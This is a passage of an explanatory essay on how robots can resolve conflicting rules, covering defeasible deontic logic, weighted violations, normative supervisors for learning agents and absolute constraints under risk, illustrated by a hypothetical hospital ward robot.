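*Runaround* itself departs from the strict order. Powell and Donovan, two engineers on Mercury, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun, so they send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and Donovan's map shows the robot running in circles around the pool.

Powell explains that the laws act through "potentials" in the robot's brain. When a robot walks into danger, the Third Law sets up a potential that turns it back. An order to go on sets up a higher potential under the Second Law, so the robot normally obeys. But Speedy was as expensive as a battleship, so the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's Third Law, and Donovan had given the order casually, which left the Second Law weak. The danger also grows as the robot gets nearer to the pool. At a certain distance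 the two potentials balance, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *i robot part three runaround* (2012).

Let c be the strength of the order, which is the same everywhere, and let d(x) be the strength of the Third Law at distance x from the pool, which rises as x falls. Speedy advances where c > d(x) and retreats where c < d(x), so it ends up at the distance where c = d(x). The two strengths are equal all the way round the pool at that distance, so Speedy can still move sideways, and it circles. If the laws were strictly ranked, the order would prevail at every distance and Speedy would walk up to the pool.

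Powell ends the deadlock by exposing himself to the lethal heat. The First Law then takes precedence and Speedy rescues him, according to the fan encyclopedia on Fandom.

If rules vary in strength, a robot can weigh an order by its urgency and need not destroy itself over a routine errand. But Speedy satisfies neither law, since it neither fetches the selenium nor gets away from the danger. A ward robot could fail in a similar way if W2 grew stronger as the robot approached an infected patient, and the robot might stop in the corridor. Speedy's trouble also came partly from missing information. Donovan told it that they needed selenium, but not that they would die if it failed to come back. If he had told it this, the First Law would have applied from the beginning.

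### Legal principles for ranking

A hospital can borrow general principles from the law instead of ranking its rules one at a time. Lawyers traditionally prefer a specific rule to a general one, a later rule to an earlier one, and a rule from a higher authority to one from a lower authority.

Specificity is the easiest of these to automate, because a program can read it off the rules' conditions. Delgrande, in *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference*, gives the example of a first-aid agent with two rules. It should give water to anyone who is overheated, but it should not give water to someone who is overheated and has a reduced level of consciousness, because that person might inhale it. In Delgrande's definition, one rule takes precedence over another when three things hold:

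- its condition implies the other rule's condition
- the other rule's condition does not imply its condition
- their conclusions contradict each other.

"Overheated and barely conscious" implies "overheated", so the rule against giving water prevails, and nobody has to enter the priority by hand.

The principle does not resolve S3. An alarm at a bed does not imply that the bed is isolated, and isolation does not imply an alarm, so neither W1 nor W2 is more specific. The hospital could add an exception that makes it obligatory to go to an isolated bed when the alarm sounds there. The exception's condition implies W2's condition, so the exception would prevail over W2. But if the exception made going there forbidden, it would prevail over W1 instead. Specificity is therefore a convenient way to record a decision about S3 once somebody has made it.

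The principles can also disagree. Suppose the ward manager issues the exception in March, and in June the infection-control team forbids robots to approach isolated beds at all. The March rule is more specific, but the June rule is later. Lawyers traditionally presume that a later general rule does not displace an earlier specific one. That is only a presumption, though, and the infection-control team may have meant the June rule to end the exception. If the team also has authority over the ward manager, the June rule prevails, because authority usually comes first. A program that used all of these principles would need the date and issuer of every rule, and a ranking of the principles.

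Legislators often avoid the problem by stating the exception themselves. Governatori and colleagues encode a section of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which prohibits credit activity without a licence. They use one rule that forbids credit activity, another that permits it for anyone with a licence, and a statement that the second rule overrides the first.

### How many pairs need a ranking

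A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten rules have 45, and an eleventh rule would add ten more. Fortunately, a pair needs a ranking only if the two rules can conflict. The five ward rules have ten pairs, of which only two can:

- W1 and W2 conflict when the alarm sounds at an isolated bed.
- W1 and W5 conflict when the robot has just been at isolated bed 1, still has to disinfect, and the alarm sounds at bed 2.

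In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm with twelve rules in simulation. They ranked one rule above the other in three of the 66 possible pairs.

However, checking rules only in pairs can miss a conflict. The robot can always obey any two of W2, W3 and W4 at once, but at night, with both beds isolated and an alarm sounding, the three together forbid every action it can take.

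People who rank duties pair by pair may also produce a cycle. Suppose the hospital adds a duty to recharge when the battery is low. The infection-control team ranks disinfecting above answering an alarm. The ward manager ranks answering an alarm above recharging. A technician ranks recharging above disinfecting, because the robot might run out of power halfway through. Each ranking is reasonable, but when all three duties apply at once, every duty has another above it. A procedure that looks for a duty that nothing outranks will find none, so it won't tell the robot what to do.

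Putting all the rules in a single list would prevent this, but the hospital would then have to compare rules that never conflict. It can instead rank only the pairs that can conflict and have a program check the ranking for cycles before the robot goes into service.

### How defeasible deontic logic reaches a verdict

Defeasible deontic logic combines the rules and the ranking in one system of proof. Its input has three parts:

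- **Facts** are statements that the program takes as given, such as "the alarm sounds at bed 1".
- **Rules** may be defeasible, so that another applicable rule can block them, or strict, so that their conclusion always follows when their condition is true.
- The **superiority relation**, written >, ranks rules whose conclusions contradict each other. It may leave some pairs unranked.

Governatori and colleagues leave out strict rules for simplicity, and the ward does not need them either. In their notation, the two rules that matter in S3 are:

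W1: alarm ⇒O go

W2: isolated ⇒O ¬go

The arrow with the O means "then it is obligatory, by default, that". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so both rules use the same arrow. Governatori and colleagues use "defeater" for a rule that blocks a prohibition without requiring anything. For example, if cars are banned on weekends with heavy air pollution, a defeater can lift the ban in an emergency.

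The program tries to prove that an action q is obligatory as follows. (The full definition also covers obligations and permissions that appear among the facts.)

1. It looks for an applicable rule that makes q obligatory. If there is none, the proof fails.
2. It collects every rule on the other side, which means every rule that requires ¬q or permits it.
3. It discards the opposing rules that do not apply.
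4. For each opposing rule that remains, it looks for an applicable rule on q's side that is superior to it. If it finds one every time, q is obligatory. If a single opposing rule survives, the proof fails.

The superior rule in step 4 can differ from the rule that the program found in step 1. Suppose two rules require the robot to go to a bed and two others forbid it. Going is obligatory if each prohibition is weaker than one of the requirements, even if neither requirement is superior to both prohibitions.

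When a proof fails in this way, the program records the obligation as refuted, which means only that no proof of it exists. The program may refute both the obligation to do q and the obligation not to do q. The difference between refuting an obligation and proving its opposite matters in S3.

Permissions work similarly. The program can prove an express permission only if an applicable rule grants it and each applicable rule that requires the opposite is overridden by a superior rule. Two permissions do not conflict, so the robot can have express permission both to do something and not to do it.

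### The isolated bed under three rankings

In S3, the alarm sounds at bed 1, which is isolated. W1, W2 and W3 all apply. W3 forbids staying at the station, and no rule opposes it, so staying is forbidden under every ranking. The table assumes the permissive default, which allows whatever the rules do not forbid.

| Ranking | Is going to bed 1 obligatory? | Is it forbidden? | What the robot may do |
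|---|---|---|---|
| W1 > W2 | yes | no | go to bed 1 |
| W2 > W1 | no | yes | go to bed 2 or call the nurse |
| unranked | no | no | go to bed 1, go to bed 2 or call the nurse |

In step 1, the program finds W1, which requires going, and then finds W2, which forbids it. If W1 ranks above W2, going is obligatory. The attempt to prove that going is forbidden starts from W2 and fails because no rule on W2's side outranks W1. The robot goes to bed 1, and W5 then requires it to disinfect.

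**If W2 ranks above W1**, the same steps make going to bed 1 forbidden. The robot must then choose between going to bed 2 and calling the nurse, and no rule favours either. A person who decided not to enter the room would call the nurse, but this robot may take linen to bed 2, because W1 has been overruled and no longer affects the choice. If the hospital wants the alarm to affect what the robot does even when it has to keep away, it needs another rule, such as one that makes calling the nurse obligatory in that case.

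When W1 and W2 are unranked, the program again finds W1 in step 1 and W2 supporting the opposite conclusion. No rule is superior to W2, so the program refutes the obligation to go. It then starts from W2, finds W1 opposing it, and refutes the obligation not to go, so neither obligation becomes a verdict.

Because the program has refuted both obligations, going to bed 1 and not going are both weakly permitted. The permissive default therefore turns an unresolved conflict between two of the hospital's rules into a permission, and the robot behaves as if neither rule existed.

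The strict default does no better. It would leave the robot with no permitted action, because no rule expressly allows any of the three actions in that row and W3 rules out staying.

It is reasonable for the logic to draw no conclusion when it has no grounds for preferring either rule. The mistake comes afterwards, when the selection procedure treats "not forbidden" as "allowed". A designer can prevent this inside the logic, because the condition of a rule may refer to obligations that the program has refuted. The hospital could add:

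alarm, isolated, ¬O go, ¬O ¬go ⇒O call the nurse

Under this rule, calling the nurse is obligatory if the alarm sounds at an isolated bed and going there is neither obligatory nor forbidden. The first two conditions, the alarm and the isolated bed, keep the rule from applying to actions that no rule mentions. If the hospital later ranks W1 and W2, the new rule automatically stops applying. At night the new rule conflicts with W4, so the hospital would have to rank that pair too. Waldner and colleagues use a similar rule to stop their robot arm when it is permitted both to enter an area and to stay out.

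### What a cycle does to the proofs

Governatori and colleagues prove that their logic never makes an action both obligatory and forbidden, provided that the facts do not already contain such a conflict and the superiority relation has no cycles. The ban on cycles is necessary because a cycle of just two rules can bring back the contradiction that the ranking was supposed to remove. Suppose one person enters W1 > W2 and another enters W2 > W1. The program can then prove that going is obligatory, because W1 defeats W2, and also that going is forbidden, because W2 defeats W1.

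The cycle of disinfecting, answering the alarm and recharging instead leaves all three actions forbidden and none obligatory. The robot can do only one of the three, which the designer encodes by making each duty also forbid the other two actions, with the same priorities. The duty to disinfect outranks the duty to answer the alarm, so the program cannot prove that answering is obligatory but can prove that it is forbidden. The same reasoning applies to the other two actions. Under the permissive default, the robot could still fetch linen.

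### Prioritised defaults

John Horty, who also designed the logic used for the intensive-care robots, proposed another way to handle exceptions. As Delgrande summarises it, Horty treats a conditional obligation as a rule of inference, much like the rules in default logic, a general system for drawing conclusions that later information may overturn. A more specific obligation overrides a more general one when the facts make it impossible to satisfy both. In Horty's example, people should not eat with their fingers, but they should eat asparagus with their fingers, so only the second obligation applies when asparagus is served. In later work, he gave the default rules an explicit order of priority.

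Horty's approach and defeasible logic give the same result for S3 when the hospital has ranked the rules. If it has not, defeasible logic produces a single set of conclusions that contains neither label. Default logic produces two sets, called extensions, which are the same two that Wright's program would list. A skeptical program using default logic also gets neither label, but it can count the extensions. There are two in S3 and only one in S4, where no rule applies, so the program can distinguish a conflict from a gap. It could not do this from the verdicts of defeasible logic alone.

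The disadvantage is that each independent conflict of this kind, with two possible outcomes, doubles the number of extensions, so ten would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The linear-time method of Governatori and colleagues avoids this problem.

Delgrande's own method compares outcomes by the rules they break, ignoring any rule that a more specific one overrides. One outcome is better than another if the other breaks all the same rules and at least one more. In S3, staying breaks W1 and W3, so it is worse than calling the nurse or going to bed 2, which each break only W1. Going to bed 1 breaks only W2. Neither {W1} nor {W2} contains the other, so the method does not rank going to bed 1 above or below those two actions. This leaves the robot with the same three actions as the unranked row of the table.

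### New cases and new exceptions

The main objection to fixed rankings is that they rank whole rules, but which rule should come first may depend on the case. W1 covers both a patient who has stopped breathing and a patient who wants a glass of water, and W2 covers both a deadly infection and a mild stomach bug. If W1 ranks above W2, the robot will risk spreading the deadly infection to bring someone a glass of water. If W2 ranks above W1, it will leave a patient who has stopped breathing to avoid spreading a mild stomach bug. Neither ranking is right for every combination of cases, and the people who chose the ranking may have had only one combination in mind.

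Defenders of explicit rules can reply that the hospital may add exceptions as it discovers them. Defeasible rules suit this well because the hospital can leave W2 unchanged and add a superior rule that makes going obligatory when the patient has stopped breathing. The new rule overrides W2 in those cases, and W2 still applies in the rest. People can also check the result because the program can report which rules applied and which one prevailed. Waldner and colleagues log this information for every decision, and they added a rule while their simulated arm was working.

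With an explicit ranking, the hospital can also check on paper which conflicts remain unresolved before any patient is at risk. If two alarms count as a tie, putting W1 above W2 resolves all ten of the ward's conflicting combinations, while putting W2 above W1 resolves only seven. The other three are the night-time cases in which W2, W3 and W4 together forbid every action.

Adding an exception works better for cases that recur than for the first case of its kind. People usually notice that an exception is missing after the robot has done the wrong thing, which is too late for that patient. The exception also needs a fact that the robot can detect. If the alarm sounds the same for a stopped heart and a request for a glass of water, no rule can separate them until the hospital changes the alarm. Each exception adds pairs of rules to check, and some exceptions will need exceptions of their own.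 Staff can see from a log that W2 prevailed over W1 on a given night, but they still have to decide whether it should have.

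## Counting the cost of violations when every action breaks a rule

In S5 it is night, both beds are isolated and the alarm sounds at bed 1, so each of the robot's four actions breaks at least one rule. One way to choose the least bad action is to give every rule a weight, a number for how bad it is to break that rule. The robot adds up the weights of the rules each action would break and takes the action with the lowest total.

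Suppose the hospital sets W1 = 5, W2 = 4, W3 = 3 and W4 = 1, and counts an unmet obligation as a violation.

| Action | Rules it breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go to bed 1 | W2 | 4 |
| Go to bed 2 | W1, W2 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Call the nurse | W1, W4 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Stay at the station | W1, W3 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

The robot goes to bed 1. If only broken prohibitions counted, W1 would drop out of the table and the robot would call the nurse instead, because that action would have the lowest cost, 1.

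The robot switches to calling the nurse once W2 exceeds 6. In general, going to bed 1 ranks above calling the nurse when W2 weighs less than W1 and W4 together. Going to bed 2 can never rank first, because it breaks W2, as going to bed 1 does, and also leaves W1 unmet. Calling the nurse ranks above staying as long as W4 weighs less than W3. To settle S5, the hospital's staff therefore only have to agree on these comparisons, not on four exact numbers.

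A robot that ranks the rules in the strict order W2, W1, W3, W4 also picks the nurse. The two methods would differ if, for example, W2 weighed 5.5. W2 would then be the heaviest rule, but a robot that adds up weights would still break it, because W1 and W4 together weigh 6.

### Planning for the least expected violation

The table compares single actions, but what a robot does now affects which rules it can follow later. Kasenberg and Scheutz apply the same idea to sequences of actions.

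They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "at some future time" and "until" to propositional logic. One of their formulas is "Always, the rooms are clean". They model the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy specifies which action the robot takes at each point.

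An existing technique finds the policy with the highest probability of satisfying all the formulas. If the robot cannot satisfy them all, that probability is zero for every policy, and the technique cannot distinguish a careful robot from a reckless one. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore change the problem:

1. At every time step, the robot chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it.
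2. A suspended norm ignores what happens in that step, and the robot pays the norm's weight.
3. Later payments count for less. A payment t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.
4. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total.

The total for one course of events is the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ times the weights of the norms suspended at step t. The planner does most of this calculation before the robot moves. If several actions score equally well, another program can choose among them to serve the robot's other goals.

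The test used a simulated vacuum cleaner in a two-room home with one person. The vacuum cleaner had up to four norms: keep all rooms clean (weight 1), do not talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5), do not get damaged (weight 200), and do not injure people or let them be injured (weight 40,000). The discount factor was 0.99.

In the first scenario the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot fully satisfy because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It vacuums for as long as it can and then recharges. Suspending the norm now and then adds up to a smaller violation than running out of power and never cleaning again.

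In the second scenario, a puddle that would damage the robot will evaporate in three steps. The violation cost is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits and meanwhile cleans up any new mess in the other room.

The third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which would injure the person and damage the robot. The person walks in with probability 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for even one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage to itself.

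In the fourth scenario the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. If it warns them and then leaves the glass on the floor forever, its violations add up to 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96. That is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

Almost all of the 103.96 is the cost of the floor staying dirty forever, and that cost depends on the discount factor γ. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum the glass and damage itself, even with the same norms and weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future violations is debatable. One alternative is to minimise the long-run average cost per step, but then temporary violations would not matter at all.

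The scenarios show that the planner correctly works out what the weights imply, but not that the weights are right, since Kasenberg and Scheutz chose them. The method also needs the full table of probabilities in advance, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With five norms, the robot has 2⁵ = 32 combinations of keeping and suspending them at every step, and with twenty it has more than a million.

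### Looking for the lesser evil

A robot that learns by trial and error usually has no such table of probabilities. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a component that works without one and checks the agent's options just before each move.

Their agent plays Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character eats pellets in a maze while ghosts wander about. Touching a ghost normally loses the game. After Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", though, the ghosts become scared for a while and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade this, which made him "vegan". The supervisor works as follows:

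1. It translates the state of the game and the available moves into facts.
2. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic derives which moves are forbidden. Moving north is forbidden, for instance, if a scared ghost is within reach to the north.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent takes whichever remaining move it expects to score best.
4. If no move remains, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It supposes each move in turn to be obligatory, counts the rules that then apply, and subtracts the rules that this supposition defeats. The move with the highest score wins, and the agent's own policy breaks ties.

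Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games for each version. These are the results for an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

| Version | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eating any ghost forbidden | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eating the blue ghost forbidden | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
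| The same, with a rule to keep out of danger spots | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor's log showed why Pac-Man still ate a few blue ghosts in the third version. Sometimes a ghost had cornered him. At other times he ate a power pellet and a ghost in a single move, when the ghost was not yet scared and the prohibition did not yet apply. The log showed four places in the maze where this could happen, and a new rule that steered him away from them removed the remaining violations.

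These games hardly test whether the agent can find the lesser evil. When Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts, both ways out break the same rule, so the agent eats the ghost its policy ranks higher. The score also gives every rule the same weight. In S5 on the ward, going to bed 1 breaks one rule and every other action breaks two. A robot that only counted broken rules would go to bed 1 however dangerous the infection was, because W2 would count for no more than the rule about calling the nurse at night. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with "weak constraints", conditions that a program may break for a penalty, and tested it on 1,000 games of Pac-Man.

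A supervisor that intervenes only at the last moment can also let the agent reach a situation where every action breaks a rule. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a self-driving car that follows a one-way street to its end and finds only a private road there. It must either enter the private road or reverse illegally. It would have avoided both if it had considered the rules when planning its route.

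For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used the supervisor during training as well. The agent receives a penalty whenever it breaks a rule, and learns to avoid places where it will have to break one. Neufeld explains that the size of the penalty makes no difference, because the agent ranks policies by compliance first and uses task performance only to break ties, so penalties of 1 and 1,000 produce the same ranking.

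The penalty is also the same however many rules an action breaks, and that is a problem in S5. All four actions earn one penalty each, so if they are equally likely to lead to violations later, the task decides. A robot with linen to collect from bed 2 would go there, which is the most expensive action in the weighted table. Neufeld's remedy is to count violations. The agent now makes three comparisons in order:

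1. It keeps the actions that minimise rule-breaking in the long run.
2. Among those, it keeps the ones that break the fewest rules now.
3. Among those, it takes the best one for its task.

In S5, still assuming equal prospects, this sends the robot to bed 1. Neufeld considered larger penalties for worse violations, but the designer would then have to search again for numbers that produce the right behaviour, and the effects of those numbers are hard to predict in a complicated setting. Counting avoids this search by giving every violation the same weight, though that is also a choice about how bad each violation is.

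Rewarding compliance instead of penalising violations can also go wrong, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) show in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. Their simulated merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, passing through an area where bandits attack. A rule forbids it to cut wood from trees, and it earns a reward r for every step at which it isn't breaking the rule. With a discount factor of 0.9, no value of r works. It must be above 103.1 to make obeying more profitable than cutting the tree, but below 60.0, or the merchant does better by staying among the bandits and collecting the reward until it can take no more damage.

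A merchant nowhere near a tree also complies with the rule, so rewarding compliance lets it earn rewards by wasting time. Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalize violations and give no reward for compliance. In the weighted table for S5, an action that breaks no rule would likewise get a penalty of 0. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also covers learning agents and defeasible norms, including conflicts in which something is obligatory but a further fact permits the agent not to do it.

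### Five agents in a rescue task

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo compared agents that follow rules with agents that add up benefits. Their simulation has a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. A user tells the agent which victim to save. Each victim must be picked up within 45 time units, and the vehicle holds two. Entering a hazard zone breaks a norm.

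Some of the agents may divert to another victim within five cells if this raises their utility:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Picking someone up is immediately worth 50. Five steps through a hazard zone, at six time units a step, carry a penalty of 30 for time, or 35 in total if each step also adds one unit of exposure. The agent therefore accepts nearly every detour. It evaluates a detour only up to the pickup, so it doesn't count the assigned victim's death if the detour later causes it. In the researchers' example, an agent on its way to John detours to pick up Sheila and misses John's deadline.

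The five agents faced the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. Each step into a hazard zone counted as a violation in both, but it took five extra time units in the first and no extra time in the second. The last column gives the results for the second condition.

| Agent | Diverts to other victims | Avoids hazard zones by rule | First checks that the assigned victim can still be saved | Assigned victim saved |
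|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The three agents that avoid hazard zones by rule committed no violations under either condition. When hazards caused delays, the rule also helped the deontic agent save the assigned victim. It succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios, compared with 72.6% for the amoral agent, which used up time before the deadline by driving through hazards. When hazards caused no delay, the amoral agent always succeeded, and the deontic agent failed in 189 of 1,000 scenarios. In that condition, entering a hazard zone does no harm in the simulation beyond the violation itself, so treating the rule as inviolable left 189 victims unsaved without preventing any other harm.

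The benefits of the check on the assigned victim outweighed its drawbacks. Without the time penalty, the dutiful agent, which first made sure it could keep its commitment, rescued an average of 1.54 victims per scenario. The utilitarian-deontic agent, which considered each detour on its own merits, rescued 1.36.

### Whether a preference is still a prohibition

The deontic agent has no list of forbidden actions. It has only a preference between states, and it swaps its next action a for an available action b that leads to a better one. Only the first item in its task list changes:

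[a, t₂, …, tₙ] becomes [b, t₂, …, tₙ]

This rule considers only the next step, with no replanning, so it does not explain how the vehicle gets back on course after stepping sideways or prevent it from entering a dead end between two hazard zones.

As long as a harmless action is available, the preference has the same effect as a prohibition, because the agent always chooses that action over entering a hazard zone. The two differ when every available action leads into a hazard zone. If entering is forbidden, the agent commits a violation whatever it does. If the agent only prefers to avoid hazards, it has no better alternative, so it carries on with its original task, and nothing in its reasoning marks the step as wrong. The researchers counted violations in a separate tally, outside the preference. The deontic agent's tally was zero, so it always had a harmless step available, and the experiment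 never reached a situation like S5.

The utilitarian-deontic and dutiful agents come closer to a real prohibition. They accept a detour only if it both raises utility and passes a test of whether it is allowed, so no amount of utility can make up for failing the test. However, the test checks only whether the victim is in a hazard zone.

### When a weight becomes a price

Putting a number on a violation invites the objection that the rule has stopped being a prohibition and become a price. A driver who pays a parking fee has done nothing wrong, while a driver who pays a fine has, even if the sums are equal. The argument can be set out in steps:

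1. A prohibition rules an action out, whatever the robot would gain by it.
2. In a weighted sum, every violation has a finite cost.
3. Other costs and benefits can add up to more than any finite cost.
4. So in some circumstances the robot will perform the forbidden action because it is the cheapest.
5. A rule that allows this is a price, so a weighted rule is not a prohibition.

*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes an agent that breaks one set of norms when the reward for complying with another outweighs the loss from the violation. Its example is a plan for building a refugee camp after a disaster. Using a permission can also reduce the agent's utility. If the agent uses its permission to build the camp further away than usual, it may lose some of the community's trust, and the system subtracts that loss from the agent's utility.

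The first step is too strict for most rules. If W2 excluded going to an isolated bed whatever was at stake, the hospital could not allow the robot in even to reach a patient who had stopped breathing. In S5, moreover, every action breaks a rule, so if W2, W3 and W4 are all prohibitions in the sense of the first step, the robot has no permitted action left. The objector then has to say which rule the robot should break, and the weights were introduced to make that comparison.

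The second step is true by definition, but the third depends on what goes into the sum. If only broken rules count, an action that breaks none always ranks above one that breaks any when single actions are compared. No errand can then justify a visit to an isolated bed, because the errand's benefit is not in the sum. The supervisor for Pac-Man gives the same protection, since it looks for a lesser evil only after finding that no move complies. The rescue agents' utility formula does not, because it weighs hazard exposure against rescues and time in one total. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner is somewhere in between. Its task of keeping the rooms clean is one of the norms, so the benefits of the job enter the sum, and the planner may also break a norm now to avoid breaking others later.

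The fourth step follows from the second and third, but the fifth confuses how the robot chooses an action with how that action is described afterwards. The weights determine the choice, but they need not determine the description. Going to bed 1 has a cost of 4 in the table, not 0, and the robot can report that it broke W2 and why. If the cost were only a fee, there would be no violation to report. So the objection is right about how a weighted rule influences the choice, but wrong that the violation disappears. A designer who wants to preserve the difference between a violation and a fee has to build in the report, because the arithmetic works equally well without it.

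### Large weights, strict tiers and small risks

Defenders of prohibitions have three ways to stop other considerations from outweighing an important rule. All three work well only when the robot knows what its actions will do.

The simplest way to put one norm above the others is to give it a very large weight. In the vacuum-cleaning test, a norm that the robot suspends forever costs 100 times its weight, because of the discount factor. Permanent dirt, damage and interruptions together cost at most (1 + 200 + 5) × 100 = 20,600. One certain and immediate injury costs 40,000, so the other violations can't outweigh it. They can still outweigh a small chance of injury. If the glass were going to lie there for only one step, and the person had a 0.4% chance of walking in, ignoring it would cost 1 for the dirt and 160 for the risk of injury. The robot would take that risk rather than suffer damage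 costing 200.

Raising the weight further causes the opposite problem. Suppose the hospital sets W2 at 1,000,000. During the day, the alarm sounds at bed 1. Bed 1 is not isolated, but bed 2 is, and the robot might enter bed 2's area by mistake. Calling the nurse instead violates W1, at a cost of 5, so the robot will go to bed 1 only if the chance of that mistake is below 5 in a million. A robot with ordinary sensors could hardly be that reliable, so the patient would always have to wait for the nurse.

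Strict tiers make this worse. If the robot compares expected violations of W2 before anything else, a one-in-a-billion chance of violating W2 will keep it away from bed 1, as long as some other action carries no such risk.

The third way is an absolute constraint that takes risk into account. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) recommends such constraints for advanced AI systems, partly because their designers may have got the systems' goals wrong. If a system calculates that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its goals are faulty than that the killing is justified. Similarly, on a smaller scale, if the robot's sum favours an action that the ward staff thought they had excluded, they should suspect that the weights are wrong.

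Barrington acknowledges that absolute rules have trouble with risk. A rule against actions that are certain to kill allows actions that will probably kill, and a rule against any risk of killing forbids driving to the supermarket. The proposed solution has three steps:

1. Work out the expected violation of duty, which is the probability of each violation times its seriousness.
2. Round it to the nearest multiple of some number n.
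3. Choose the action with the smallest rounded violation, and break ties by expected value.

Suppose entering an isolated area counts as a violation of 1 and n is 0.1. A 1% risk of entering gives an expected violation of 0.01, which rounds to 0, so the robot may go to bed 1 and help the patient. A 30% risk gives 0.3, which isn't rounded, so no benefit can justify the action if another action's expected violation rounds to 0. Rounding the expected violation is better than ignoring small probabilities because the result also depends on how serious the violation is. A small chance of killing one person may round to 0 when the same chance of killing a billion people does not.

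Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. If two actions carry nearly the same high risk, but the slightly riskier one would do a great deal of good, their expected violations usually round to the same figure, and the robot chooses the one that does more good. A method that always took the smaller risk would give up that benefit to avoid a negligible increase in risk.

Oddly, under this method an uncertain agent should sometimes do what he should not do if he knew the facts, whatever they were. Barrington illustrates this with a revolver. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a gun at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills her but saves many other people. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger frightens her and saves nobody. If a 1% risk of killing is rounded to zero, Ronnie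 should pull the trigger, because the possible benefit is large. Yet he should not pull it if he knows that the loaded chamber is next, because killing is forbidden, or if he knows that an empty one is next, because he would frighten Amber for nothing.

So Ronnie should do something that he would reject whichever way the facts turned out. This violates the sure-thing principle of decision theory, which says that if you ought to do something whether or not a certain fact holds, you ought to do it even when you don't know whether the fact holds. Barrington accepts the result, arguing that only uncertainty lifts the prohibition while leaving the benefit possible. This position is consistent, but it means that better information can make an action forbidden when nothing about the action has changed.

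Small risks add up. An action that is certain to kill could be divided into a hundred actions that each carry a 1% risk, and every one of them would round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as an agent uses up its allowance of risk. The ward robot would need a rule like this, because if it passes the isolated area a hundred times a week with a 1% risk of entering each time, it has about a 63% chance of entering at least once. Someone at the hospital would then have to decide whether the allowance covers a shift, a month or the robot's working life, and whether two robots share it.

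### Where the weights come from

Someone has to supply the numbers, or at least the comparisons, that each of these methods needs. W. D. Ross, whose 1930 book introduced the idea of prima facie duties, offered no formula for weighing them. He held that when duties conflict, people must rely on moral judgement, and that the "moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics". Hooker and Kim quote this remark in their 2018 paper *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, where they criticize Anderson and Anderson, two researchers who turned Ross's approach into a computer program.

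In one of the Andersons' cases, a doctor has prescribed a medicine that would make a patient slightly more comfortable. The system reminds the patient, who refuses to take it, and the system must then decide whether to notify the overseer. Three duties are relevant, and each option gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates each one.

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
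|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons take the right answer, "don't notify", from the work of two biomedical ethicists. They give the program many such cases along with the ethicists' answers, instead of fixing weights and adding up the rows. The program then uses inductive logic programming to search for a general principle that fits all the cases. The principle it found is that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

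This is easier than choosing numbers directly. Few nurses could say whether W2 should weigh 4 or 7, but most could say whether the robot should enter an isolated room or leave the patient waiting and wake a colleague. A program could infer from enough such answers whether the weight should be above or below 6.

Hooker and Kim object that any flaws in the answers then carry over into the program. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that in experiments, people's moral intuitions have shifted with irrelevant details of the situation. They add that professional ethicists do no better than other people. This claim is weaker than it first appears because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite examined whether ethicists live up to their beliefs and did not study their intuitions directly.

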